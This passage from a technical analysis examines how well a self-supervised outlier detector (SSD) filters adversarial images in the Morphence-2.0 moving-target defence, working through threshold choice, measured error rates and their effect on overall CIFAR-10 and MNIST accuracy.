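| ImageNet, relative Mahalanobis | 95.23 | 73.33 | 65.11 | 50.99 |
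| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 55.74 | 68.43 | 58.09 | 48.40 |
| ImageNet, confidence | 4.08 | 70.45 | 60.76 | 22.21 |

The ImageNet rows are for a ResNet-50. Lorenz and colleagues also tested a Swin-T, a newer type of network, but the printed Swin-T results are identical to those for the 200-class subset. This suggests a copying error, so neither set is reliable.

On CIFAR-10, with 95% of benign images passing, all 16 detectors missed at least 38% of the images from each attack. The Mahalanobis distance missed 48% of PGD images and 64% of FGSM images. On ImageNet, it separated PGD images from benign ones almost perfectly but did no better than chance on FGSM and DeepFool. So whether an attacked image counts as an outlier can depend on the attack, even with the same classifier and detector.

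Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6% against PGD on ImageNet, so they nearly always rated attacked images as more typical than benign ones. This is probably because PGD keeps changing an image after the classifier has misclassified it, until the classifier has very high confidence in the wrong class. A detector that treats low confidence as the sign of an outlier then rates the image as very typical.

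These detectors use the features or outputs of the classifier under attack, whereas SSD has its own encoder, so their error rates don't directly apply to SSD. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also places attacked images close to ordinary ones. In its comparison of several detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, FGSM images and mirrored images scored closer to ordinary images than butterflies or handwritten digits did.

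Lorenz and colleagues use the label "adversarial OOD", but they describe adversarial examples as altered versions of ordinary data. Their starting definition allows only changes that preserve an image's meaning, so an attacked image belongs to the same distribution as the original. They add that the attack changes which parts of the image the classifier relies on. The contrast with Amich and Eshete is partly one of terminology, because Lorenz and colleagues start from what the image shows, while Amich and Eshete start from whether its features are common in the training data. These criteria can disagree about the same image, since a picture of an ordinary cat can contain a pixel pattern that no camera would produce.

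The choice of definition matters for the filter because it determines what researchers try to build. Karunanayake and colleagues define a robust OOD detector as one that still accepts an ordinary image after any small perturbation. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly criticises earlier detectors for needlessly flagging attacked images of familiar things. But a detector that fully met this goal would accept every adversarial example made from an ordinary image, so it would be useless as an attack filter. Progress in robust OOD detection could therefore make detectors worse at the filtering Amich and Eshete use them for.

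### What decides the answer for a self-supervised encoder

An attacker who doesn't know about the filter computes a change against the classifier only. Let v be the shift that this change causes in the encoder's features. With one cluster, and with z as the features of the original image, SSD's score after the attack is

s(x′) = s(x) + 2(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v + vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

The starting score s(x) varies from one benign image to the next. The middle term is positive if the attack pushes the features farther from the centre and negative if it pushes them towards it. The last term is never negative, grows with the square of the shift, and gives the most weight to movement along low-variance directions.

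If the direction of the shift is independent of the image's starting point, the middle term averages to zero and adversarial images score higher on average. Variation in s(x) can still hide the increase for a single image.

As a rough estimate, suppose the encoder has 2,048 features that follow a normal distribution. Benign scores then average 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, and an attack must raise the average by about 220 for the filter to keep both error rates at 5%. A shift along a single axis would have to be about 15 standard deviations long, but a shift spread evenly over all the axes would need only a third of a standard deviation on each. SSD's feature vectors all have length 1, so they don't follow this model exactly, but an attack that moves many features slightly could still be detectable.

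There is some evidence that attacks on a classifier also move the features of a separate encoder. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) uses a fixed SimCLR encoder to measure the distance between each image and its attacked copy. Across seven attack types at three sizes, the average distance correlated strongly (0.854) with how often people noticed the change. But a filter doesn't have access to the original image, so it must compare the attacked copy with the whole training set, which is harder.

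Moayeri and Feizi also trained a simple linear detector on the encoder's features. With five examples of each attack type, it correctly classified 68.5% of ImageNet images as benign or attacked, where guessing would give about 50%. The same method did more than six points worse with features from a supervised network. So the features carry some information about single attacks, but this detector, unlike SSD, was trained on examples of attacks.

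*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier et al., 2021) found that attacks on a classifier also raise the contrastive loss, even though the attacker ignores it. This is weaker evidence for SSD because the paper computed the loss from the attacked classifier's own features, and an independent encoder may be less affected.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, adversarial changes raise the contrastive loss more than random changes of the same strength do. The adversarial changes were chosen to raise that loss, so the result doesn't show how the encoder reacts to an attack on a separate classifier.

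Very large changes are easier to detect, at least with a distance score. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) altered images so heavily that a person would no longer recognise them, but the model kept its correct prediction. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images, while confidence-based detectors flagged none. The images are almost the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples, so the result is little evidence about how well detectors handle changes of 8/255.

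Ordinary attacks may move a contrastive encoder's features along low-variance directions, but this is still conjecture. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the partial success of the Mahalanobis distance to its use of the covariance matrix, but they take this explanation from earlier work, and their features come from supervised classifiers.

### How contrastive training could help or hurt

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore certain alterations, such as cropping and colour changes. An attack that resembles one of these may barely change the encoder's features. Moayeri and Feizi found signs of this with attacks that recolour the image. People easily noticed large colour changes, but the features of the original and attacked images were closer together than for other equally visible attacks. Moayeri and Feizi attributed this to the colour changes used in SimCLR's training.

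FGSM and PGD add fine patterns across the whole image, unlike the crops and colour changes that the encoder is trained to ignore. The encoder hasn't been directly trained to ignore these patterns, so they may change its features more. Training also pushes the features of different images apart, even if both show a cat, so the encoder can't simply ignore small differences between images of the same class.

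Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, found that contrastive models are more sensitive to attacks when they are trained without labels, because this training pushes apart images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM attack with a limit of 8/255 cut the accuracy of a self-supervised contrastive model from 92.7% to 26.8%, and that of a contrastive model trained with labels from 95.5% to 38.8%. In the self-supervised model, images from different classes were on average only 1.19 times as far apart as images from the same class, compared with 1.98 times in the labelled one. Gupta and colleagues argue that this weak separation makes it easier to push an image into the wrong class.

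The high sensitivity that hurts a classifier could help a detector, since a small alteration would move the features farther. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Gupta and colleagues attacked each model directly, and a change computed against a different classifier might move the contrastive features much less. The wide spread of features could also weaken the detector. It increases the variance within the training data, which the Mahalanobis distance divides by, so the same shift would add less to the score.

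## What error rates were measured when such a score was used as a filter?

Amich and colleagues tested SSD as a filter in front of a working image classifier. At one threshold on CIFAR-10, SSD flagged 8% of benign images, all FGSM images and 44% of PGD images. At a slightly lower threshold, it also flagged the rest of the PGD images and more benign ones. On MNIST, they report no errors for any of these three groups. These are good results for a detector trained without labels or examples of attacks, but they depend heavily on the exact threshold, and the false-positive rates don't match the rule that Amich and colleagues used to set it.

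### A pool of ten models

*Morphence-2.0* is a moving target defence. An attacker who finds an image that fools a fixed model can use it again and again, so the defence replaces its models at regular intervals. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, described the first version, which had no filter. Both versions build a pool of n models from one accurate base model:

1. Copy the base model n times and add random noise to the weights of each copy.
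2. Retrain each copy on its own altered version of the training set, for instance with the images shifted or rotated. If a copy remains much less accurate than the base model, start it again with less noise.
3. Adversarially train p of the n copies, with some benign images mixed in to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

Each pool has ten models. In the version with the filter, five of the ten are adversarially trained for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10. For this training, Amich and Eshete used PGD and C&W images on MNIST, but only PGD images on CIFAR-10 to save time. Each pool expires after answering 1,000 queries, so a test of 5,000 images uses five pools.

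Step 2 alters the training sets because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In a CIFAR-10 test without any adversarially trained copies, an FGSM image that fooled one copy also fooled another 95% of the time when all the copies had the same training data, and 86% of the time when the data was altered. Replacing an undefended model with a similar one is therefore a weak defence against FGSM, and the method depends heavily on sending the adversarial image to a robust model instead.

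The filter sends images with an SSD score below τ to the undefended branch and the rest to the robust branch. The most confident model in the chosen branch supplies the label. On CIFAR-10, the undefended branch has only one model, so that model labels every image that passes the filter until the pool expires. Amich and colleagues describe replacing the pool but don't describe replacing the detector. If the detector and threshold stay fixed, an image that passes once will pass every time.

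### Why the threshold is a percentile

Setting τ at the highest score in a sample of benign images would let every image in the sample through the filter. Amich and colleagues rejected this rule after plotting the scores of benign and FGSM images from CIFAR-10. Most FGSM images scored higher than most benign ones, but a few benign images scored at least as high as most FGSM images. A single such image in the sample would raise τ enough to let most attacks through.

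Collecting more benign images makes this worse, because a larger sample usually has a higher maximum. In the invented bell curves from the previous section, benign scores average 100 and attacked scores average 120, both with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of 1,000 benign scores would be about 165 on average, and a filter set there would catch about 1% of attacked images. With 10,000 benign scores, the maximum would be about 177 and the filter would catch 0.2%. The 95th percentile of benign scores stays close to 133 for both sample sizes, and a filter set there would catch 26%.

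Amich and colleagues therefore use a percentile. They take a subset of the benign training images, which they call the tuning data X_τ, and set

τ = k-th percentile of { M(x) : x in X_τ }

where M(x) is the SSD score of image x. The defender accepts some false alarms so that a few odd images don't decide the threshold.

The rule needs no examples of attacks, but the defender still has to choose k. On CIFAR-10, values of k from 85 to 95 put the threshold above the average benign score and below the average FGSM score, and Amich and colleagues tested 90 and 95. They say k can be changed to suit the dataset and the attack, but a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't adjust k to suit it. Although the 95th percentile was below the average FGSM score, it let more than half of the PGD images through.

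### The measured shares

The first version of Morphence is a useful baseline. All ten models classify the image, and the system returns the most confident model's label. Amich and Eshete expected the undefended models to be more confident on benign images and the robust models to do better on attacked ones. They decided against a majority vote because adversarially trained models are less accurate on benign images. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) describes a later moving target defence that does use a majority vote. Choosing the most confident model also divides the images between robust and undefended models, so its errors can be counted like a filter's.

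The table treats an image as flagged if its label came from an adversarially trained model.

| Data and rule | Benign flagged (FPR) | FGSM flagged | PGD flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most confident model | 9% | 42% | almost none |
| CIFAR-10, SSD at the 95th percentile | 8% | 100% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, SSD at the 90th percentile | no figure in the text; at least 12% by the estimate below | 100% | 100% |
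| MNIST, SSD at either percentile | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The top two rows have nearly the same false-positive rate, but SSD caught all the FGSM images instead of 42%, and 44% of the PGD images instead of almost none. This is the best evidence in the paper that the distance score improves detection.

Confidence probably fails on PGD because the attack makes the model give the wrong answer with very high confidence, as it did in the tests by Lorenz and colleagues. Amich and colleagues computed their PGD images against the base model. The undefended model in the pool is a slightly altered copy of the base model, so its confidence in the wrong answer is likely to be just as high.

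Amich and colleagues call these shares "scheduling precision", but precision usually means the share of flagged images that are attacks. Their 44% for PGD is a detection rate, and their 92% for benign images is 1 − α. In a test with 5,000 images of each kind, the filter would flag 2,200 PGD images and 400 benign ones, for a precision of 85%. If a smaller share of the images were attacks, precision would be lower even if both rates stayed the same.

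Amich and colleagues write only that the filter did worse on benign CIFAR-10 images at the 90th percentile, but their accuracy figures imply a lower bound on the false-positive rate. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points between the two thresholds, and an image's label can change only if the image goes to the other branch. At least 3.9% of benign images must therefore have switched, in addition to the 8% already flagged, which makes the false-positive rate about 12% or more. It is probably higher, since the robust models also classify most benign images correctly and a switch often makes no difference. The estimate assumes that both runs used the same pools, which seems likely because the accuracy on FGSM images is identical to two decimal places at both thresholds.

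Amich and colleagues do not report in their discussion what share of C&W or SPSA images the filter caught. Their accuracy figures suggest that it missed some C&W images on MNIST, where accuracy under C&W was 4.13 points higher with the threshold at the 90th percentile than at the 95th. If the images and pools were the same at both thresholds, at least 4% of C&W images passed the filter at the 95th. The filter therefore seems to have caught every FGSM and PGD image on MNIST, but not every C&W image.

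### More than half of the PGD scores lie in a narrow band

All the PGD images on CIFAR-10 scored at or above the 90th percentile of the tuning data, but only 44% reached the 95th. Raising the filter's threshold from the 90th to the 95th percentile would therefore raise the false-negative rate from 0% to 56%, although only 5% of the tuning images score between the two.

Neither figure is a dependable estimate of how often the filter misses PGD images. Even with the same encoder and attack, a different random sample of tuning images would give a slightly different threshold. The standard error of the 95th percentile is about 0.7 percentile points with 1,000 tuning images and about 2.2 with 100. If the PGD scores were spread evenly across the band, moving the threshold by one percentile point would change the false-negative rate by 11 percentage points. A shift of one standard error would then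 change the rate by about 8 percentage points with 1,000 tuning images and about 24 with 100. Amich and colleagues don't give the size of their tuning set.

The 100% detection rate at the 90th percentile may not have much margin either. If a slightly different attack lowered every PGD score by the width of the band, at least 56% of the images would fall below the lower threshold and pass.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment described in the previous section, SSD flagged 87% of PGD images at a perturbation limit of 0.2. Here the limit was 0.3, which should make the attack easier to detect, but SSD flagged only about half that percentage at the 95th percentile. This suggests that a detection rate from one setup is a poor guide to the rate in another. It doesn't show that larger perturbations are harder to detect, because the two experiments may also have used different thresholds and attack settings.

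### False-positive rates that don't match the rule

If new benign images resemble the tuning images, a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of them. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 8%, or about 400 of 5,000 images instead of 250. Random sampling of the test images would typically change the count by only about 15, so it can't explain the difference.

The most likely cause is that the tuning images came from the training set. τ would then be too low, as is any SSD threshold based on images the detector has learned from. To produce the 8%, the 95th percentile of the tuning scores would only have to equal the 92nd percentile of the scores of new images. Sehwag and colleagues avoid this problem by using held-out images. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes the same precaution in conformal inference, a family of methods that control error rates by comparing new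 scores with those of a reference sample. Amich and colleagues write only that their tuning images are a subset of the training data, so this explanation is wrong if SSD did not learn from that subset.

A small tuning set could also explain the higher false-positive rate. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, if the reference scores happen to be low, new inputs generally look more unusual, because they are all compared with the same reference sample. Testing more images doesn't average this error out. With 100 tuning images, a false-positive rate of 8% instead of 5% would be unremarkable. With 1,000, the same rate would be more than four standard errors above 5%, and overfitting would be the better explanation.

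The MNIST figures are harder to explain. The filter should have flagged about 250 of the 5,000 benign images with the threshold at the 95th percentile and about 500 at the 90th, but Amich and colleagues report that all 5,000 went to the undefended models. Even if they rounded to the nearest whole percent, the filter flagged at most 25 images. By definition, about a tenth of the tuning images score at or above the 90th-percentile threshold, so the tuning images must have scored much higher than the test images, whereas overfitting would make them score lower.

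Outliers in the tuning set could raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination often pushes the false-positive rate well below its intended level. But to lower the rate from 10% to nearly zero, outliers would have to make up almost a tenth of the tuning set, and Amich and colleagues describe the tuning images as benign. Processing the tuning and test images differently might also have lowered the rate, though there is no direct evidence that the experiment did so. The 0% rate remains unexplained, and it would be unwise to expect a percentile threshold to produce it elsewhere.

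### What the experiment covers

The measurements used 5,000 queries on each of two datasets of small images with ten classes each. That is enough to measure a share to within about 1.5 percentage points for one detector and one threshold. The measurements give little evidence of how the result would vary with another encoder or tuning set. Amich and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, without a range over repeated runs.

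The size of the attacks is a bigger limitation. All the attacks used the limit of 0.3, probably almost ten times the usual 8/255, and Amich and colleagues give no routing shares for smaller changes. In the closest comparison, Lorenz and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis distance at 8/255, and it missed about half of the PGD images and nearly two-thirds of the FGSM images. Their detector used a supervised classifier's features, so SSD might do better, but it was far from catching every FGSM image.

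The FGSM images may also have been unusually easy to detect because some of their pixel values were outside the valid range. Amich and colleagues refer readers to Amich and Eshete's 2021 paper for details of the attacks, and its appendix lists a 0-to-1 limit on FGSM's pixel values only for MNIST. If nothing else limited the values on CIFAR-10, the attack could have raised a pixel from 0.9 to 1.2, which no valid image on that scale contains. A detector could flag such an image without being able to recognise an attack that stays within the valid range. The appendix lists the 0-to-1 limit for PGD without confining it to MNIST, which might help explain why PGD was harder to catch.

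The PGD results matter most for the choice of threshold, but they are the hardest to check. Amich and colleagues published their code on GitHub under the name um-dsp, with instructions for reproducing their main results. The instructions list C&W, FGSM and SPSA as the available attacks, but not PGD. To find out where the PGD scores lie between the two thresholds, a reader would have to add the attack and choose its settings.

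## How do the filter's errors change the accuracy of the whole system?

When Amich and colleagues lowered the threshold on CIFAR-10 from the 95th percentile to the 90th, accuracy on PGD images rose from 28.19% to 52.04%, and accuracy on benign images fell from 83.34% to 79.44%. Both changes depend on how many images the filter sends to each branch and how accurate each branch is on the images it gets.

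### Two weighted averages

The filter passes a share 1 − α of benign images to the undefended branch and sends the remaining share α to the robust branch. The system's clean accuracy is therefore

clean accuracy = (1 − α) × U_pass + α × R_flag

where U_pass is the undefended branch's accuracy on the benign images that pass, and R_flag is the robust branch's accuracy on the benign images that the filter flags. For attacked images, marked with a prime, the formula is

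robust accuracy = (1 − β) × R′_flag + β × U′_pass

Suppose a filter flags 10% of benign images and misses 30% of attacks. The undefended branch correctly classifies 90% of the benign images that pass and 10% of the attacks that pass. The robust branch correctly classifies 80% of the flagged benign images and 50% of the flagged attacks. Clean accuracy is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%, and robust accuracy is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

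The formulas are exact only if each accuracy is measured on the images that reach its branch. Papers usually give a model's accuracy on all benign or all attacked images. Using those averages in the formulas assumes that flagged images are no harder to classify than the rest.

The benign images that a detector flags may well be harder to classify than the rest. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone labelled 92.49% of benign images correctly. The table gives the share of benign images that the classifier labelled correctly and the detector did not flag. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the flagged benign images, calculated from the drop in that share. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share drops by 3.79 percentage points, so the classifier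 was right on about 3.79/5 = 76% of the flagged images.

| Benign images flagged | Correct and not flagged | Classifier's accuracy on the flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.70% | 76% |
| 10% | 84.73% | 78% |
| 25% | 71.71% | 83% |
| 50% | 48.70% | 88% |

The images with the highest scores are the hardest to classify. This is expected, because this detector gives extra weight to images near the classifier's decision boundary. SSD has a separate encoder, so it might show this pattern less strongly.

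Harder images do not necessarily make false alarms more costly. The clean-accuracy formula can also take the form

clean accuracy = U − α × (U_flag − R_flag)

where U is the undefended branch's accuracy on all benign images and U_flag is its accuracy on the flagged ones. The cost of a false alarm depends on the difference between the two branches on the same images. If both branches would get a blurry photograph wrong, sending it to the robust branch costs nothing.

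### The formulas and the CIFAR-10 results

The table shows the accuracy (%) that Amich and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Nine of the ten models in each pool are adversarially trained. Without the filter, the system uses the label from the most confident of the ten models.

| Images | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Ten models, no filter | Filter at 95th percentile | Filter at 90th percentile |
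|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 83.63 | 75.37 | 82.65 | 83.34 | 79.44 |
| FGSM | 19.98 | 36.62 | 38.78 | 46.82 | 46.82 |
| PGD | 10.13 | 14.47 | 10.28 | 28.19 | 52.04 |
| C&W | 1.25 | 1.34 | 40.91 | 45.08 | 44.67 |
| SPSA | 38.96 | 59.08 | 62.83 | 70.06 | 75.13 |

PGD allows the best check of the robust-accuracy formula. At the 90th percentile the filter flagged every PGD image, so 52.04% is the robust branch's accuracy on all of them. At the 95th it flagged 44%. With the undefended model's 10.13% for the images that pass, the formula gives

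0.44 × 52.04% + 0.56 × 10.13% = 28.6%

The measured accuracy was 28.19%. With 5,000 images, a difference of 0.4 points is within sampling error. This suggests that the PGD images above the higher threshold were about as hard for the robust branch as those below it, though the check tests only the weighted sum of the accuracies, not each one.

The same calculation underestimates accuracy for the version without a filter, where an adversarially trained model labeled 42% of FGSM images. The average accuracies give 0.42 × 46.82% + 0.58 × 19.98% = 31.3%, but the system was right on 38.78%. The likely reason is that a robust model tends to supply the label when it is confident, which is also when it is more often right. A distance score does not depend on the robust models' confidence, so the calculation may work better for SSD than for a confidence rule.

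At the 95th percentile, the filter flagged 8% of benign images. The accuracy predicted from the two single models' averages is 82.97% for all benign images, and the measured accuracy was 83.34%. This check can't be done for SPSA, because the attack queries the deployed system, so each system faced a different set of images.

### The robust branch limits the gain

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the filter caught every PGD image, but the system still mislabeled 48% of them. At both thresholds, the system mislabeled 53% of the FGSM images. A better detector could not lower that error rate, because the filter already caught every FGSM image.

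The robust-accuracy formula shows why, if R′ stands for the robust branch's accuracy on all attacked images:

robust accuracy = R′ − β × (R′_pass − U′_pass)

Missed attacks reduce accuracy below R′ as long as the robust branch would classify them more accurately than the undefended branch does. Accuracy could exceed R′ only if the filter passed attacks that the undefended branch classifies correctly and the robust branch does not. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the branches' accuracies differ by about 42 points, so each extra 10 points of detection adds about 4.2 points of robust accuracy.

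Without the filter, the system classified only 10.28% of PGD images correctly, even though nine of its ten models were adversarially trained. The tenth was undefended, and its confident wrong answers nearly always overrode the others. The filter's only effect is to exclude this model when an image is flagged, which raises accuracy by 41.8 points on PGD at the lower threshold, but by only 8 points on FGSM.

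A defender could get the same protection from PGD without a detector by removing the undefended model from the pool. The most useful comparison would therefore be with a pool of the nine robust models alone, but the accuracy table of Amich and colleagues has no entry for that pool. If it had the same clean accuracy as the single adversarially trained model, 75.37%, the filter at the 90th percentile would gain about 4 points of clean accuracy without losing any PGD accuracy. At the 95th percentile, it would gain about 8 points of clean accuracy and lose 24 points of PGD accuracy.

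The single adversarially trained model classified only 14.47% of PGD images correctly, compared with 52.04% for the robust branch, but the two probably faced different kinds of attack. The PGD attacks on the ten-model systems targeted the base model, which is not in the pool. The attacks on the single model seem to have targeted it directly, because C&W reduced its accuracy to 1.34%, and C&W images made for another model rarely work so well. The 52% limit therefore applies to attacks on the base model, and a direct attack on the robust branch could lower it.

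### Blending the branches instead of choosing one

A hard filter gives one branch full control of each image. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, use a detector to set a weight w between 0 and 1 and then average the probabilities from the two models:

p(x) = (1 − w) × p_undefended(x) + w × p_robust(x)

Setting w to 0 or 1 gives a hard filter again. Values in between can help because the robust model in their tests was usually confident when it was right under attack and unsure when it was wrong on benign images. For example, the undefended model might call an attacked cat a dog with probability 1. If the robust model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, and its weight w is 0.6, the blend gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.43. On a benign cat, the robust model might wrongly give "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. If the undefended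 model gives "cat" 0.98 and "dog" 0.02, the blend favours "cat" by 0.57 to 0.37. The same weight produces the right label for both images, so the detector doesn't have to tell them apart.

The table gives accuracy (%) on benign images and under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255. In all three rows, the blend was trained with attacks from AutoAttack.

| Models | Undefended, benign | Robust, benign / attacked | Blend, benign / attacked |
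|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, older robust model | 95.28 | 84.92 / 53.09 | 91.51 / 42.78 |
| CIFAR-10, newer robust model | 98.50 | 93.25 / 70.69 | 95.23 / 68.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 | 69.17 / 36.98 | 80.90 / 32.94 |

The blend never matches the robust model's accuracy under attack. It comes within 2.6 points when it uses the newer robust model, but falls more than 10 points short with the older one. The trade-off is more favourable on CIFAR-100, where, out of 10,000 images of each kind, the blend correctly labels 1,173 more benign images than the robust model but 404 fewer attacked ones. The detector used for these results was trained on attacks, unlike SSD.

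More recent systems show a similar pattern. *Divided We Fall* (2025) trains several models together with a soft gate that weights their answers. It lost less clean accuracy than standard adversarial training, but its robust accuracy, like its competitors', fell under stronger attacks. In *Robust Experts* (2025), a learned gate selects parts of a network, called experts, for each image. On benign images, the gate in the largest model did better than any single expert. Under a PGD attack, most gates did worse than using the best single expert for every image. The attack can therefore cause routing errors that reduce accuracy by more than choosing experts for each image improves it.

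Filtering can also weaken defences in other fields. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) compares 37 multi-stage malware detectors and finds that filtering files at an early stage does not improve robustness. Systems without a filtering threshold best balanced robustness against the computation required, because the threshold gives attackers an additional target. Those systems also trained their later stages on more data, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

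### C&W images often fail without any filter

On CIFAR-10, C&W cut the accuracy of both single models to about 1%, but the ten-model system without a filter still classified 40.91% of the images correctly. Amich and colleagues attribute this to poor transfer, meaning an image made to fool one model often fails to fool another. C&W probably transfers badly because it looks for a change barely large enough to fool its target, so a model with slightly different decision boundaries may still give the right label. FGSM uses the full perturbation limit, so its images are more likely to fool related models.

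This effect doesn't require adversarial training. In a separate test with pools of four models without adversarial training, accuracy under C&W was about 42% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on MNIST. Adversarially training more of the models seemed to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without a filter, accuracy under C&W was 44.50% when eight of the ten models were adversarially trained and 40.91% when nine were.

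The robust-accuracy formula therefore has to use the accuracy of the models in the pool. Many C&W images that the filter misses still get the right label in the undefended branch, although the base model was right on only 1.25% of C&W images. For PGD it hardly matters which models' accuracy is used, because those images fool the base model and its altered copies about equally often.

The MNIST results include a case where the filter reduced accuracy. Five of the ten models in these pools are adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy in percent.

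| Images | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Ten models, no filter | Filter at 95th percentile | Filter at 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99.72 | 97.17 | 99.04 | 99.58 | 99.58 |
| FGSM | 9.98 | 42.38 | 71.43 | 86.48 | 86.48 |
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.14 | 58.02 | 94.08 | 94.08 |
| C&W | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.75 | 92.28 | 96.41 |
| SPSA | 29.04 | 59.43 | 97.77 | 98.07 | 98.62 |

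Adding the filter lowered accuracy under C&W by 5.47 points at the higher threshold and by 1.34 at the lower one. With the filter, only the five models in one branch can label an image, instead of all ten. A speculative explanation for the loss is that C&W images leave the models they fool with low confidence, so a larger group is more likely to include a confident model with the right answer. Filtering helped greatly against PGD and FGSM on the same dataset, so an average over all attacks would hide the loss under C&W.

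The average gain that Amich and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 gives the filter too much credit. They write that their filtered system beats adversarial training by an average of 22 points. At the 95th percentile, C&W accounts for more than half of the total gain over the four attacks, and most of that gain was there before they added the filter. Compared with the unfiltered ten-model system, the filtered system gains an average of 9.3 points at the 95th percentile and 16.5 at the 90th. Its clean accuracy is 0.7 points higher at the 95th percentile and 3.2 points lower at the 90th.

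### The lower threshold was expensive for benign images

With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the filtered system was only 0.29 points less accurate on benign CIFAR-10 images than the base model. Moving the threshold to the 90th percentile reduced accuracy by another 3.9 points, or 195 of the 5,000 test images. By definition, only about 5% of the tuning images score between the two thresholds, so a loss this large is surprising.

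The loss in accuracy equals the share of images that changed branch multiplied by the fall in accuracy on those images. The table lists combinations of these two values that would produce a loss of 3.9 points.

| Additional benign images flagged | Fall in accuracy on those images |
|---|---|
| 3.9% | 100 points |
| 5% | 78 points |
| 10% | 39 points |
| 20% | 19.5 points |
| 47% | 8.3 points |

The first row uses the lower bound for the false-positive rate, about 12%, which is almost certainly too low. Even if 5% of the images moved, the robust branch could have been right on at most 22% of them. That would be very poor for adversarially trained models, since the one used alone was right on 75% of all benign images.

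The last row uses the 8.26-point difference between the two single models. It implies that the filter flagged about 55% of all benign images at the 90th percentile, including the 8% it already flagged at the 95th. The true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%, or higher if the branches differ by less than the single models do.

Another possibility is that the robust branch is much less accurate on benign images than the single adversarially trained model. The branch takes its label from the most confident of nine models, so one model that is often confidently wrong could cause many errors. The training procedure makes this less likely by retraining any model whose clean accuracy falls too far below the base model's, but the defender chooses the allowed gap and could make it large. Reporting the robust branch's accuracy on the flagged benign images would show whether this explanation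 is right.

### What would happen if the system rejected flagged images

Amich and colleagues chose to keep answering suspicious users. They argue that attackers are hard to identify from a series of queries, so a system that tried would often deny service to legitimate users. The same filter could still reject individual images, and the formulas show how that would change the whole system's accuracy.

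At the 95th percentile, 56% of PGD images pass to the undefended branch, which misclassifies about 90% of them. About 50% of all PGD images would therefore get a wrong label, 6% a right one, and 44% none. The table compares this with routing. The rejection rows assume that passed images are of average difficulty.

| Images and response | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, routing at the 95th | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0% |
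| PGD, rejection at the 95th | 5.7% | 50.3% | 44% |
| PGD, routing at the 90th | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% |
| PGD, rejection at the 90th | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Benign, routing at the 95th | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Benign, rejection at the 95th | 76.9% | 15.1% | 8% |

At the 90th percentile, rejection would prevent every error on PGD images, but at least 12% of benign images would get no label, or more than half if the high estimate above is right.

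### Accuracy needs the share answered beside it

The rejecting system's accuracy on PGD images at the 95th percentile depends on how the experimenter counts rejections. It is 49.7% if rejecting an attack counts as a success, 5.7% if it counts as an error, and 10.1% if only answered images count. The routing system's accuracy is 28.2% under all three methods. Rejection therefore scores higher than routing only when rejecting an attack counts as a success.

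Many papers count a rejected attack as a success. *GAT* (2019) does this, and notes that error is then no longer one minus accuracy. It counts a benign image as a success only if the filter accepts it and the label is correct. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) uses a similar rule and reports that its detector raised system accuracy on attacked images from 14.0% to 81.3%. The 81.3% includes rejected images, though a reader could easily take it as the share labelled correctly.

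*Less is More* (Liu, Chen and Chen, 2018) shows how misleading that reading can be. It tests an MNIST classifier combined with a detector against an iterative form of FGSM. Its overall accuracy counts an image as correct if the detector catches it or the classifier labels it correctly. The last column is calculated in the same way but leaves out the rejected images.

| Attack steps | Detected | Classifier's accuracy | Overall "accuracy" | Answered correctly |
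|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.80% | 99.84% | 99.89% | 66.1% |
| 10 | 85.47% | 72.72% | 96.03% | 10.6% |
| 15 | 96.31% | 1.71% | 96.37% | 0.06% |

Overall accuracy is above 96% in every row, but the share of images with a correct label falls from two-thirds to almost zero. The detector misses two-thirds of the weakest attacks, but this does no harm because nearly all of them fail to fool the classifier.

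This calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch attacks that fool the classifier and attacks that don't. Yun and colleagues tested this assumption on three adversarially trained classifiers, using an attack designed to both fool the classifier and evade their detector.

| Classifier's robust accuracy | Attacks detected | Predicted for the system | Measured for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
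| 6.84% | 72.13% | 74.03% | 77.44% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 68.34% | 74.57% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 88.10% | 83.08% |

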